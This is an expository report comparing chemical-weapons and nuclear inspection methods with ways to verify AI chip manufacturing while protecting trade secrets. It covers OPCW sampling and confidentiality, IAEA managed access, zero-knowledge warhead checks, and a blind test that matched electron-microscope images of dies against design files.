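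The OPCW's detailed policy, revised in 2017 (OPCW), treats a sample as information because analysis could reveal things irrelevant to the treaty. If inspectors collect a secret unrelated to the treaty, they must return it or destroy it under the inspected state's supervision. They can also leave behind any removable part of their equipment that holds such a secret. Photographs and plans that they need only for one plant can stay locked up there.

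A chip agreement could use the same arrangement for SEM images. The foundry would keep them in a safe that neither side could open alone, and the inspection agency would have no central archive for thieves to target. The images would still be available if a dispute arose later. TSMC, for example, relied on an earlier teardown to defend itself in a dispute.

A company can use managed access to hide what inspectors don't need to see. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests covering equipment, blacking out parts of records, logging off computers and planning routes that avoid sensitive areas. The company must identify its own secrets, because the US officials who accompany the inspectors will not otherwise treat them as confidential. But a state that hides something must still show that it is complying, and it cannot use secrecy to remove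 a relevant finding from the inspectors' report.

These rules would work less well for a chip that contains several companies' secrets. The annex lets states, but not companies, declare information confidential. A chemical company can usually ask its own government to do this, but if a foundry in Taiwan made a chip for an American designer, the designer would depend on Taiwan's government to protect its circuit. A chip agreement should therefore let every company with secrets in a die claim confidentiality for them itself.

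### Who pays if an inspector leaks a secret

The annex exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff break the secrecy rules. The OPCW's head can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but neither step would compensate a company that had lost a secret.

Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, a company can sue the United States for taking its property even if a foreign inspector leaked the secret. The law treats the inspector's action as one the United States took for a public purpose. This gives companies a clearer right to compensation than Monsanto had when it sued over its pesticide data.

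The company must first present enough evidence that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its information without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. The court considers how valuable the information was, how easily others could get it, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That last test would work best for unreleased chips, since rivals can buy and open chips already on sale.

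Claims for compensation of this kind are slow because the company must give a year's notice before suing in the main claims court. The government must use that year to seek redress through diplomacy and other means. Companies can also sue for other wrongs by inspectors, and the government cannot claim immunity in either kind of case. Companies can also sue foreign companies that received or used the stolen information.

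The law also punishes the people and governments behind a leak:

| Who | When the penalties apply | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspectors and officials | The United States has had to accept liability for what they did | At least ten years without US weapons, controlled technology or bank loans; frozen assets |
| Foreign people and companies | They knowingly helped or encouraged such a person to disclose a US company's secrets | The same |
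| Foreign governments | The President finds persuasive information that they did so | At least five years without US weapons, controlled technology or most aid |
| Foreign traffickers in US companies' secrets | A US national has a proven claim to the secret | A ban on entering the United States, which extends to their spouses and young children |

These penalties apply to foreign governments, against which a company could do little alone. If an inspector acted on a foreign state's instructions, the US government can also sue that state to recover its money. But the President can waive the sanctions on a country for national security reasons, so a powerful state or close ally might escape them. The sanctions cover only secrets taken from Americans, from the US government, or during inspections on US territory, so they would protect a Taiwanese foundry's factory in Arizona but not its factories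 in Taiwan.

### A breach by two inspectors

The OPCW has recorded at least one serious breach of confidentiality, which did not involve a company's secrets. It arose from the OPCW's 2018 investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how an inspector who had played a minor part in the investigation wrote his own assessment of two gas cylinders found there. He recruited university professors to help, against his team leader's instructions. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained documents and images from the OPCW's most sensitive category.

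A version of his assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. The investigators could not establish who had sent it there. They also found that a second former inspector had kept discussing classified details with staff after he left. They judged both men's breaches to be deliberate and serious. The OPCW's head said they were "not whistle-blowers", according to the Daily Herald. Both men refused to cooperate, so this account is mainly the OPCW's.

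Both men disagreed with the investigation's conclusions, and neither seems to have wanted money or commercial advantage. Penalties aimed at industrial spies might not stop someone who leaks because of such a disagreement. An inspector who believed colleagues had wrongly approved a forbidden chip could leak SEM images to prove it. A chip inspection agency should therefore let inspectors take such disagreements to an outside expert who has permission to see the images.

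Governments may also target the laboratories. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* reports that Russian agents tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network. Russia's foreign minister publicly quoted a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on samples from a poisoning case. The OPCW offers a secure electronic channel to states and its partner laboratories, but states do not have to use it, according to an OPCW (2025) note.

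### Taking and dividing a sample

The US Bureau of Industry and Security described the sampling procedure in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for companies. The OPCW was then about to begin an 18-month trial of sampling at Schedule 2 plants. It had sampled at such plants only a few times before.

1. The inspectors ask for a sample. US officials check that the request follows the rules, then agree with the inspectors on the method of analysis and the specific chemicals to test for.
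2. Where possible, the plant's own staff take the sample while the inspectors and officials watch. They normally take it from a point that the company has already agreed to.
3. The inspectors divide the sample into eight portions. Two are for analysis at the plant and four are for outside laboratories if needed. The US officials keep one, and the inspectors and officials hold the last one jointly.
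4. The inspectors analyse the sample at the plant where possible, using their own equipment or the company's. The company can ask for any unused portions back.

The instrument is a portable gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components. The spectrometer then breaks each component into charged fragments and measures their masses, producing a spectrum that can be used to identify the component, much like a fingerprint. The instrument can detect restricted chemicals at concentrations as low as 1 to 10 parts per million. It shows only whether a chemical is present, not how much there is, so inspectors don't learn the company's recipe from the proportions.

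Inspectors need some assurance that a negative result doesn't come from a faulty instrument, so they run a test mixture of known chemicals before the sample and again at the end of the day. They also run clean solvent to check for contamination. Chip inspectors could test their comparison software in a similar way, using one die that everyone knows matches its layout file and another that everyone knows does not.

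The bulletin also recommends that the company test material from the same point beforehand, with only US officials present. This gives an honest company time to prepare an explanation for a surprising result. Advance testing would be riskier with chips, because a dishonest factory could use it to find out which changes the software misses.

If the results at the plant are unclear, the treaty requires the inspectors to send portions of the sample to at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW. But the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* forbids them to send any sample from the United States to a foreign laboratory. In 2006 the only two approved laboratories in the country were an Army centre and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the government. The ban keeps American companies' samples away from foreign competitors,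 but other states have to trust laboratories that work for the government under inspection.

Taiwan or South Korea might well demand the same rule for dies. Inspectors could not avoid the rule by bringing their own instrument, because delayering and imaging a modern chip takes equipment worth millions of dollars. They would probably need a permanent laboratory in each major chip-making country, with international staff and equipment that both sides had checked.

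### How AMDIS hides the rest of the sample

The instrument records every component it can detect, including ones unrelated to chemical weapons. To hide those, the inspectors use a program called AMDIS (Automated Mass Spectral Deconvolution and Identification System), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed. AMDIS separates overlapping signals into a spectrum for each component and compares each spectrum with the OPCW's library of known chemicals. It counts a target chemical as identified if a spectrum scores above 80% against that chemical's library entry. The final result displays only the target chemical.

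The bulletin's diagram shows that a computer stores the instrument's data before AMDIS analyses it. The program therefore hides data that already exists, and someone who could open the stored file might recover it. A company can reduce this risk by having the analysis done with AMDIS on its own instrument, but the inspectors then have to trust a machine owned by the company they are checking. Nuclear inspectors face the same conflict with information barriers, and chip inspectors would too, because the microscope has to photograph the wires before any software can reduce the pictures to a yes or no.

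US rules can also limit the analysis in a challenge inspection, which another state can request if it suspects a violation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the analysis may test only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, unless the parties agree otherwise. No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

### What inspectors lose by seeing less

According to the OPCW Laboratory's poster, restricted analysis "may limit analytical chemists' ability to fully characterize the constituents of the sample". In restricted mode, chemists cannot compare the sample with general libraries of ordinary chemicals, which makes false alarms harder to investigate. With full access, a chemist might find a harmless impurity that explains the result. The poster describes false alarms as one of the biggest challenges because a wrong accusation can damage relations between states.

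Inspectors can also miss a banned substance if the library does not contain it. The poster acknowledges that a plant might be making such a chemical. In about 2014 the library held data on roughly 5,000 chemicals, but many entries in the schedules cover whole families of substances. One entry in Schedule 1, for example, covers the nerve agent VX and its close relatives. The definition lets three parts of the molecule vary. Two parts have at least four permitted forms each. The third can be a hydrogen atom or any of a large set of carbon groups. Even without groups that contain rings or more than nine carbon atoms, it has 373 possible forms, so the number of substances is at least:

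4 × 4 × 373 = 5,968

This one entry therefore covers more substances than the whole library held. Most of them have probably never been made, and the OPCW adds to the library every year, but the gap is unlikely to close completely. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*, described on the website of India's national authority for the treaty, covers every scheduled chemical that states have declared to the OPCW but still isn't comprehensive. A chemist might recognise the family of an unlisted relative from its full spectrum, but AMDIS would not display that spectrum.

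The OPCW accepts these gaps in routine inspections, but when it investigates an alleged attack, chemists may look for any substance, scheduled or not. A chip agreement could work similarly. Inspectors would normally receive only a yes or no, but if a match failed, they could examine more of the images under rules the parties had agreed in advance.

### Why chips need a register instead of a blacklist

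AMDIS can hide most of a sample's contents because the parties have already agreed which chemicals matter and can recognise those chemicals by their spectra. There is no equivalent list of forbidden circuits for chips. An AI agreement would more likely set a limit on performance, which engineers could exceed with many different circuit designs. A new forbidden accelerator would match nothing in a library of known ones, so software like AMDIS would not flag it.

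A register of declared designs would avoid this problem because inspectors would flag dies that matched no entry, rather than dies that matched one. A missing entry would then cause trouble for the factory instead of hiding a violation, so honest designers would have a good reason to keep the register complete.

But the register would be much more sensitive than the OPCW's library. The library describes chemicals in general and contains no secrets from the plant under inspection. A chip register would have to contain layout files, or something derived from them, for every declared design. If inspectors could open those files, the register would expose more than the SEM images do. Inspectors would need a way to compare a die with its registered design that doesn't let them read the whole design.

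A match would also prove only that the factory had made what it declared. Someone would still have to decide whether the declared design was within the agreement's limits. That examination would need more information than a yes or no, but it would happen only once for each design, before production. It could take place in the designer's offices, under restrictions like those courts impose on experts who read layout files.

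Comparing a die with its layout file would require a stricter threshold than AMDIS's 80%. If the software approved any die that matched over 80% of its area, a factory could change 160 square millimetres of an 800-square-millimetre die and still pass, which would be enough room for many extra calculating units. But if the software required a perfect match, ordinary manufacturing variation and imaging errors would cause constant false alarms. Designers also sometimes make small repairs to a chip's design after production has begun, and they would have to register each new version.

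A die cannot be split into eight equivalent portions the way a well-mixed chemical sample can, but inspectors could take eight dies from the same batch, destroy two or three, and seal the rest for a second laboratory to examine if the factory disputed the result. A dishonest factory could put different circuits on different dies, so the inspectors should choose the dies themselves and pick at random which ones to open first.

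## Nuclear inspections: limited access and measurements that hide the design

Under a long-standing and now routine compromise, nuclear inspectors may enter sensitive halls at uranium enrichment plants but don't see inside the most secret machines. For nuclear warheads, physicists have tested a way to compare two objects without making a picture of either, but it has worked only in the laboratory.

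### The dispute over centrifuge halls

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to no more than 5% for reactor fuel. Many use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines connected by pipes in groups called cascades. An operator who rearranged the pipes could make highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235 and can be used in weapons.

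The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that this is not happening. But centrifuge designs are valuable commercial secrets, and they could also help another country build a bomb. An inspector who learned too much might therefore spread the technology that inspections are meant to contain.

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors in. They could look around outside, but that gave no assurance that the plant was keeping to its declared enrichment. The dispute ended with the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which six countries (the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) took part alongside the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear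 inspectorate.

According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disagreements over access and other basic issues delayed a model approach for more than a decade, until the project produced one in the early 1980s. Some of the hardest arguments were between allies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared a centrifuge programme, and by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the Almelo plant. The governments of the countries where an AI chip is designed and manufactured could easily have the same argument. They would do better to have it before an agreement takes effect, because factories could make a great many chips during a similar delay.

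### What inspectors may see at two hours' notice

The compromise is called limited-frequency unannounced access, which the IAEA defines as a routine inspection at centrifuge plants with a declared enrichment of 5% or less. It gives inspectors short-notice access to the cascade halls while protecting sensitive details of the process.

Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, report that these visits typically happen 4 to 14 times a year, and that inspectors usually ask to enter the hall within two hours of notifying the authorities. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. The guide describes what inspectors can normally do in the hall:

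| Part of the hall | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|
| Pipes between centrifuges | They trace the pipes by eye, compare them with reference photographs and measure enrichment from outside |
| Surfaces | They wipe them to collect traces of uranium |
| Gas inside the cascade | The rules allow samples, but plants seldom do |
| Rotors, bearings and other internal parts | None; the casing hides them |
| Instrument displays | The operator may cover readings that it has not agreed to share |

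Plants also generally forbid the IAEA to install video cameras in the hall.

This works because the pipes inspectors need to see are outside the machines the operator wants to hide. Inspectors can also measure how enriched the uranium is without learning how the centrifuges enriched it.

A die is harder to divide up in this way. Inspectors could image only the metal wiring, skipping the transistors and the cross-section, and still detect a completely different circuit because its wiring would be different. That would protect many of the foundry's secrets, though not the spacing of its wires. But it would do little to protect the designer's secrets, because the wiring reveals the circuit.

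The notice period would also need to be shorter for chip factories. Two hours is long enough to cover a display but probably too short to rebuild the pipework of a cascade, whereas a chip factory could move a box of forbidden wafers in minutes.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) explains that some enrichment plant operators report each movement of uranium to an electronic mailbox, usually within a day, and cannot retract the report. They then keep the uranium cylinder in an agreed place for a set time in case inspectors choose to check it. A foundry could similarly report each finished batch and its declared design, then hold the batch until inspectors had decided whether to take a die. It would have to commit to a declaration before it knew which batches they would sample.

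The IAEA has added measures like these partly because it now recognises that some plants could make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon faster than the Hexapartite approach assumed. Inspectors have wiped surfaces for traces of uranium since 1996, but permanent monitoring has been harder. Urenco, the company that grew out of the British, German and Dutch programme, removed an enrichment monitor from its plant at Capenhurst in England, and in 2019 the IAEA was still waiting for a replacement. When it opened a training and research centre with the IAEA, Urenco acknowledged that centrifuge technology still makes effective verification difficult. A chip agreement should therefore let the parties revise their access rules as factories change.

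### Managed access under the Additional Protocol

Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more places than their basic agreement does. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

Under Article 7 of the protocol, which covers managed access, a state can ask for arrangements that change how inspectors check a site. It can do this "to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information", for safety and security, or to stop the spread of weapons technology. However, the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

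The protocol published by the UK Government (2024) also requires the inspectors' agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

Operators must identify in advance what they want to protect and explain why. The IAEA prefers to keep inspectors away from a sensitive spot, for example by agreeing on a fixed route through the hall, and accepts curtains or covers only where that isn't enough. If an operator hides too much, Durst and colleagues write, the inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, and the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The inspectors typically then announce another visit, after the two sides have clarified the limits on access.

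Even with these limits, inspectors sometimes record more than they need. For example, the laser scanner they use to check that a plant matches its declared design produces images that show intricate details. The usual solution is to keep sensitive images and drawings at the plant, in a container that both the IAEA and the state have sealed. This prevents inspectors from taking the material away but not from seeing it, as with the photographs that chemical inspectors leave behind.

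### Attributes, templates and information barriers

A country would not let foreign inspectors see the inside of a nuclear warhead. But if a treaty limited the number of warheads, inspectors would need to know that an object in a closed container was a real warhead. Otherwise a country could dismantle dummies and keep its weapons.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) describes two ways to check whether an object is a genuine warhead. In an attribute check, the parties agree on properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and test for them. In a template check, they compare the object with a reference warhead they already accept as genuine.

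Attribute checks don't need a reference warhead, but they are easier to cheat. Once the host (the country that owns the warheads) knows the thresholds, it knows which dummies would pass. Template checks can catch more kinds of cheating, but they need a detailed measurement of a secret object.

An agreement on AI chips would probably need both attribute checks and template checks. Testing whether a chip stays within a limit on performance or transistor count is an attribute check, and the US rule on chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors already uses such a limit. Comparing a sampled die with its declared design is a template check.

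For warheads, both kinds of check have traditionally relied on an information barrier. This is a set of equipment and procedures that takes a sensitive measurement but shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. The software that chemical inspectors use to hide unlisted substances has a similar purpose.

An information barrier still contains the secret, so both sides have to trust it. The host must be sure that the machine cannot store or leak the measurement, and the inspectors must be sure that the green light reflects a real measurement. These demands conflict because whichever side builds or stores the machine could tamper with it. More complicated electronics give both sides more to worry about. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) note in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*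 that building a barrier both sides trust has proved difficult.

### How to prove that two things match

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid measuring the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals.

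If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number. Bob still doesn't know that number, because he never learned how many marbles were in the last two buckets at the start. Alice could have cheated by preparing one unequal pair, but that would have worked only if Bob left that pair until last, which has a one in ten chance. They can repeat the test until Bob is satisfied.

### Detectors that the host fills in advance

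In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a protocol in *Nature* that applies this idea to warheads. It uses neutrons, which pass through a warhead much as X-rays pass through a body. Detectors behind the warhead count the neutrons that get through. Ordinarily, these counts would form a picture of the inside.

To prevent this, the host "preloads" each detector with some counts before the inspection. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 with nothing in the way, but only 700 behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads it with the missing 500. When the inspectors put a genuine warhead in front of it, the total comes to 1,200. Every other detector also reaches 1,200, so the result looks as if no warhead had been there.

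The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to match a dummy. The inspectors guard against this by deciding at random which detectors to use with which object. An inspection would go like this:

1. The host declares a group of identical warheads, including at least one reference warhead that inspectors trust. They might, for example, choose it from a missile in active service.
2. The host measures its warheads in private and preloads one set of detectors for each warhead in the group.
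3. The inspectors choose the angle and energy of the neutron beam, then assign the sets of detectors to the warheads at random.
4. Both sides monitor the strength of the beam with their own instruments while it passes through each warhead.
5. Both sides read the detectors and apply a statistical test that they have already agreed on. The inspectors can then test some of the detectors again to make sure that they work properly.

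Philippe and colleagues calculated how often a cheating host would succeed. Its best strategy is to replace every warhead except the reference with a dummy, and to preload all but one of the sets to match the dummies. The host gets away with this if the one honest set happens to go to the reference warhead. With *n* objects in total, the chance of that is 1/*n*. Otherwise, the host must hope that the test misses a mismatch, which has a probability of at most *β*. The overall chance of success is therefore at most:

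1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, this comes to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. A second independent round would reduce it to about 0.04.

The counts also vary randomly, and the protocol has to ensure that this noise doesn't reveal anything. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical variation is the square root of the average, or about 35 for an average of 1,200. When the preload matches the warhead, the totals should follow this distribution around 1,200 whatever the warhead contains. The inspectors could have generated similar numbers on a computer, so they learn nothing about its design from them.

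The readings hide the design only if the host preloads the detectors correctly and presents a real warhead. Otherwise, features of the object start to appear in the readings, which gives a host with real secrets another reason not to cheat. The host also needs to measure very accurately, because small errors in its measurements could leak information if inspectors averaged the results from many warheads. Inspectors must be limited to counting, because other measurements of the detectors, such as how radioactive they had become, might reveal the preload.

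### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead. They arranged the cubes in a pattern under an aluminium cover. Steel blocks more neutrons than aluminium does, so each arrangement lets a different pattern of neutrons through.

The detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place until someone counts them, so the host can preload a tube simply by exposing it to the beam beforehand. The tubes have no electronics that the host could rig or the inspectors could use to spy. Pressurising the gel for about ten minutes turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the tubes can be used again.

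The researchers preloaded the tubes for the reference pattern and then tested one identical pattern and four fakes. They took ten exposures of each and added up the counts, aiming for a flat total of 1,191 bubbles per tube. The table gives the probability that an identical object would produce readings at least as uneven as the ones they saw:

| Object under the cover | Probability |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
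| Pattern reversed from left to right | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The identical pattern gave readings that looked like ordinary noise. Three of the four fakes were obvious, but the fourth would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject an object only when the probability was below 1%. A 5% threshold would have caught it, but would also have rejected about one in twenty genuine objects. More bubbles or repeated tests would make this choice easier. In an earlier run with only about 154 bubbles per tube, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues had to average five inspections to detect the same change (*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*).

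The experiment shows that preloading works, but not how often an inspection would go wrong, because it produced only one combined result for each object. The researchers also used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and beam energy. A host could build a dummy that looked right at that angle and energy, which is why the full protocol lets inspectors vary both.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp et al., 2016) describes a different method, which checks an object's shape and isotopes at the same time without revealing either. Isotopes matter because a dummy could have the right shape but contain uranium that is useless for a bomb.

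### From the laboratory to a treaty

No arms control treaty is publicly known to use a zero-knowledge check on warheads. Research has continued, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a laboratory test of a technique that can distinguish isotopes. But tests on metal cubes leave out much of what makes a real inspection difficult. Innovation Toronto's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate novel technique* mentions the problem of storing preloaded detectors so that inspectors trust them and the host's secrets stay safe, and the question of whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at a real warhead in a sensitive military site.

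*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes tracking warheads with commitments (sealed digital records that a country cannot change later) and digital zero-knowledge proofs. Together, these would let a country show that its records comply with a treaty without revealing sensitive operational data. The system is still a proposal, and its designers want to study how it could work with the systems of other nuclear powers, such as China and India. Inspectors also could not tell from records alone whether a particular object is a warhead, just as they could not tell from a foundry's records what is in a die.

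Chip inspectors therefore can't adopt a proven system from warhead inspections, but they would have some practical advantages. A die is not dangerous to handle, and a foundry makes thousands of copies, so inspectors could repeat a test many times.

### Why a microscope needs an information barrier

The warhead method protects the secret because the inspectors' detectors never record it. Delayering records the chip's design in images before any software can reduce them to a yes or no. The microscope and its computer therefore become an information barrier, with the same problem of trust. The chip's designer would worry that the equipment kept a copy of the images, and the inspectors would worry that the factory had programmed it to approve every chip.

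As a precaution in the warhead protocol, the host makes more detectors than it needs, and the inspectors choose which to use and take others home to test. The parties to a chip agreement could likewise buy several identical computers, choose one at random for the comparison, and let the inspectors take another apart. Afterwards, they could destroy the storage of the computer they used. These steps would be much harder with the microscope, which is expensive and has complicated electronics of its own.

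A better solution would be to measure only the differences between two dies, as the bubble detectors do with warheads. There is no obvious way to do this with an electron microscope. The Princeton experiment needed seven detectors, whereas imaging a single layer of a large AI die would need about 32 trillion pixels, each with its own preload.

The two dies would also have to line up almost perfectly. If one were a few nanometres out of place, the readings would fail to cancel along the edges of the wires, and the inspectors would see an outline of the circuit. Small manufacturing variations would have a similar effect even with perfect alignment, so an honest factory could accidentally reveal its customer's design.

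A foundry would also have less incentive not to cheat than a country in a warhead inspection, because the country risks exposing its own secrets, while the foundry might mainly expose the chip designer's.

Coarser measurements would make alignment easier and reveal less of the circuit. Each of the seven tubes covered a broad strip of the object, yet together they detected a single missing steel cube. A chip measurement that blurred thousands of wires together might still show that a factory had substituted a different accelerator. It would probably miss a few altered gates, so the parties would have to decide how small a change inspectors need to detect.

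## Experiments on checking a chip against a design that stays mostly hidden

Inspectors who compare a die with its declared design would normally see both in full. Two lines of research suggest that they could make the comparison while seeing much less. In one, a laboratory matched real dies with their design files using little more than the outlines and labels of the cells. In the other, cryptographers proved facts about circuits without revealing the circuits. No published experiment appears to have combined the two, as an inspection that keeps the design secret would require.

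### Forty differences among 3.4 million cells

The best evidence on matching dies with design files comes from a blind test by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They were concerned that a company could send a harmless design to an outside foundry and get back a chip that someone had altered during manufacture or transport. Inspectors would have the same concern about a design they had approved.

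The researchers split into a red team, which created 40 differences between four chips and their design files, and a blue team, which had to find them without knowing where they were. The chips came from four process generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and contained 3,410,580 standard cells in total. According to All About Circuits, the red team could not alter the finished chips, so it changed the design files. This was a reasonable substitute, because either change creates a mismatch between the die and the file. But the red team chose the positions at random, whereas a dishonest foundry would choose changes that were hard to see.

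For each chip, the altered file differed from the die in ten places. In four of them, the file showed a filler cell where the die had a logic cell, as if the foundry had added the logic cell. Filler cells contain no logic and only occupy the gaps between working cells. In the other six places, the file named a different cell of the same size.

The blue team compared each chip with its file as follows:

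1. It milled into the package from the back and etched away the silicon underneath the circuit. The cells are at the bottom of the die, so this exposed them without removing the metal layers one by one.
2. It photographed the exposed surface with an electron microscope and joined the overlapping images into one picture.
3. It read the position and label of every cell from the design file. It then flipped and rotated these positions, because a view from the back is a mirror image, and corrected a slight distortion that came from joining the images.
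4. It cut the picture into individual cells and gave each one its label from the file.
5. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright spots. Vias in a supposed filler cell suggested that someone had added logic.
6. The software compared every other cell with a reference picture of a cell that had the same label. If the two looked different, it flagged the cell for a person to check.

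| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area compared (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Comparison time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Differences found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False flags | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences. It missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the images were noisier. The software also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of which Puschner and colleagues trace to dust or debris on the die. According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers said machine learning would probably have caught the changes they missed.

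*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* later applied a new method to the same images and detected all 24 replaced cells. The method reduced false flags for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but increased them from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software mistook bright specks for vias. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this was not a new blind test. The later study also found that some substitutions of one cell for another cannot be seen in such images, although designers can avoid the affected cells with almost no overhead.

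Even the newest of these chips is several generations older than a leading AI accelerator. Cells with different functions already looked more alike at 28 nanometres than on the older chips, and the 2026 study predicts that this trend will continue. No laboratory appears to have published a comparable blind test on a smaller process. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would take years to image a large AI die.

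### What the design file can leave out

For this kind of comparison, the designer only has to provide where the cells are, how large they are and which ones should look the same. The software takes its reference pictures from the die itself, so it doesn't need the library's drawing of each cell.

*Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) contains the researchers' images and design files cut down to roughly this information. Each file gives an outline and an anonymous label for every standard cell. Cells of the same type share a label, and a keyword in the label identifies filler. The files leave out the shapes inside the cells, the wiring between them and everything outside the standard-cell area.

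A rival could still learn a lot from such a file. An AI chip's repeated calculating units would appear as repeated arrangements of labels, revealing much of the floor plan. The anonymous labels are also weak protection, because they work like a simple substitution cipher. The most common small cells are probably basic gates such as inverters and NANDs, just as the most common symbol in a coded English message probably stands for E. But the file contains no wiring, so the rival could not read the netlist from it.

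Designers could make the labels harder to decode by using a different set in each small area of the die. The software would then compare each cell only with others in the same area. This would hide some of the repetition, but rare cells might have no nearby copy for comparison.

The images reveal much more than the reduced file because they show the inside of every cell. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* combined up to 50 images of each cell type to reconstruct its pattern of vias. Someone who knew the cell library could use such patterns to replace the anonymous labels with the real functions. Reducing the design file therefore protects little if inspectors keep the images. However, images taken from the back leave out most of the metal wiring, so they are less useful to a thief than images of every layer.

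The missing wiring also limits what inspectors can check, because a factory could connect the same cells differently and the pictures from the back might look identical. Inspectors could also check the metal layers, perhaps with the wire-tracing software from Gehrmann and colleagues, but a rival would need those same layers to reconstruct the netlist. The parties would have to decide whether a dishonest factory could do enough harm through wiring changes alone to justify that loss of secrecy.

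This check could also miss two other kinds of change. The software compares copies of a cell with each other, so it would not detect a factory replacing every copy in the same way. A chip altered like this would be unlikely to work as an accelerator, because its logic would change throughout. A more practical concern is that the reduced files cover only standard cells. An AI chip also has large memory blocks and may have custom-drawn circuits, and inspectors would need another way to compare those.

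### What to do with 150,000 false flags

The 517 false flags look like a small price for checking 3.4 million cells, but AI chips are much larger. An accelerator with tens of billions of transistors could plausibly have a billion cells. At the same rate, it would produce this many false flags:

517 ÷ 3,410,580 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 150,000

This is only a rough estimate, because the false-flag rate varied widely between the four chips. The 65-nanometre chip had one false flag per 95,000 cells, which would mean about 10,000 on the larger chip. The 90-nanometre chip had one per 3,300 cells, which would mean about 300,000.

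Each flag gives inspectors a reason to ask for more detail. Spending one minute on each of 150,000 flags would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The flagged cells would make up only 0.015% of the chip, but a library typically has just hundreds of cell types, so the flags could easily include most of them. An honest foundry might therefore reveal nearly all of its secret library to inspectors while explaining flags caused by dust.

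Either side could also abuse the flags. Inspectors who wanted to study a particular block could insist on resolving every flag in it. A factory that had altered a few cells might prepare the die badly to hide the real differences among thousands of false ones.

A second die from the same batch would remove many of the false flags, because dust is unlikely to land on the same cell twice. Dust and debris caused 161 flags in the experiment, or about 47 per million cells, which would mean 47,000 on a chip with a billion cells. If the dirt falls independently on each die, the number of cells that it would affect on both is about:

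0.000047 × 0.000047 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 2

A change the foundry made in its masks would appear on both dies. Inspectors would have to prepare the second die in the same way, but would need to photograph only the flagged places. Checking a second die would not help with cells that the software misreads every time, or with a change the foundry made to only one of the dies.

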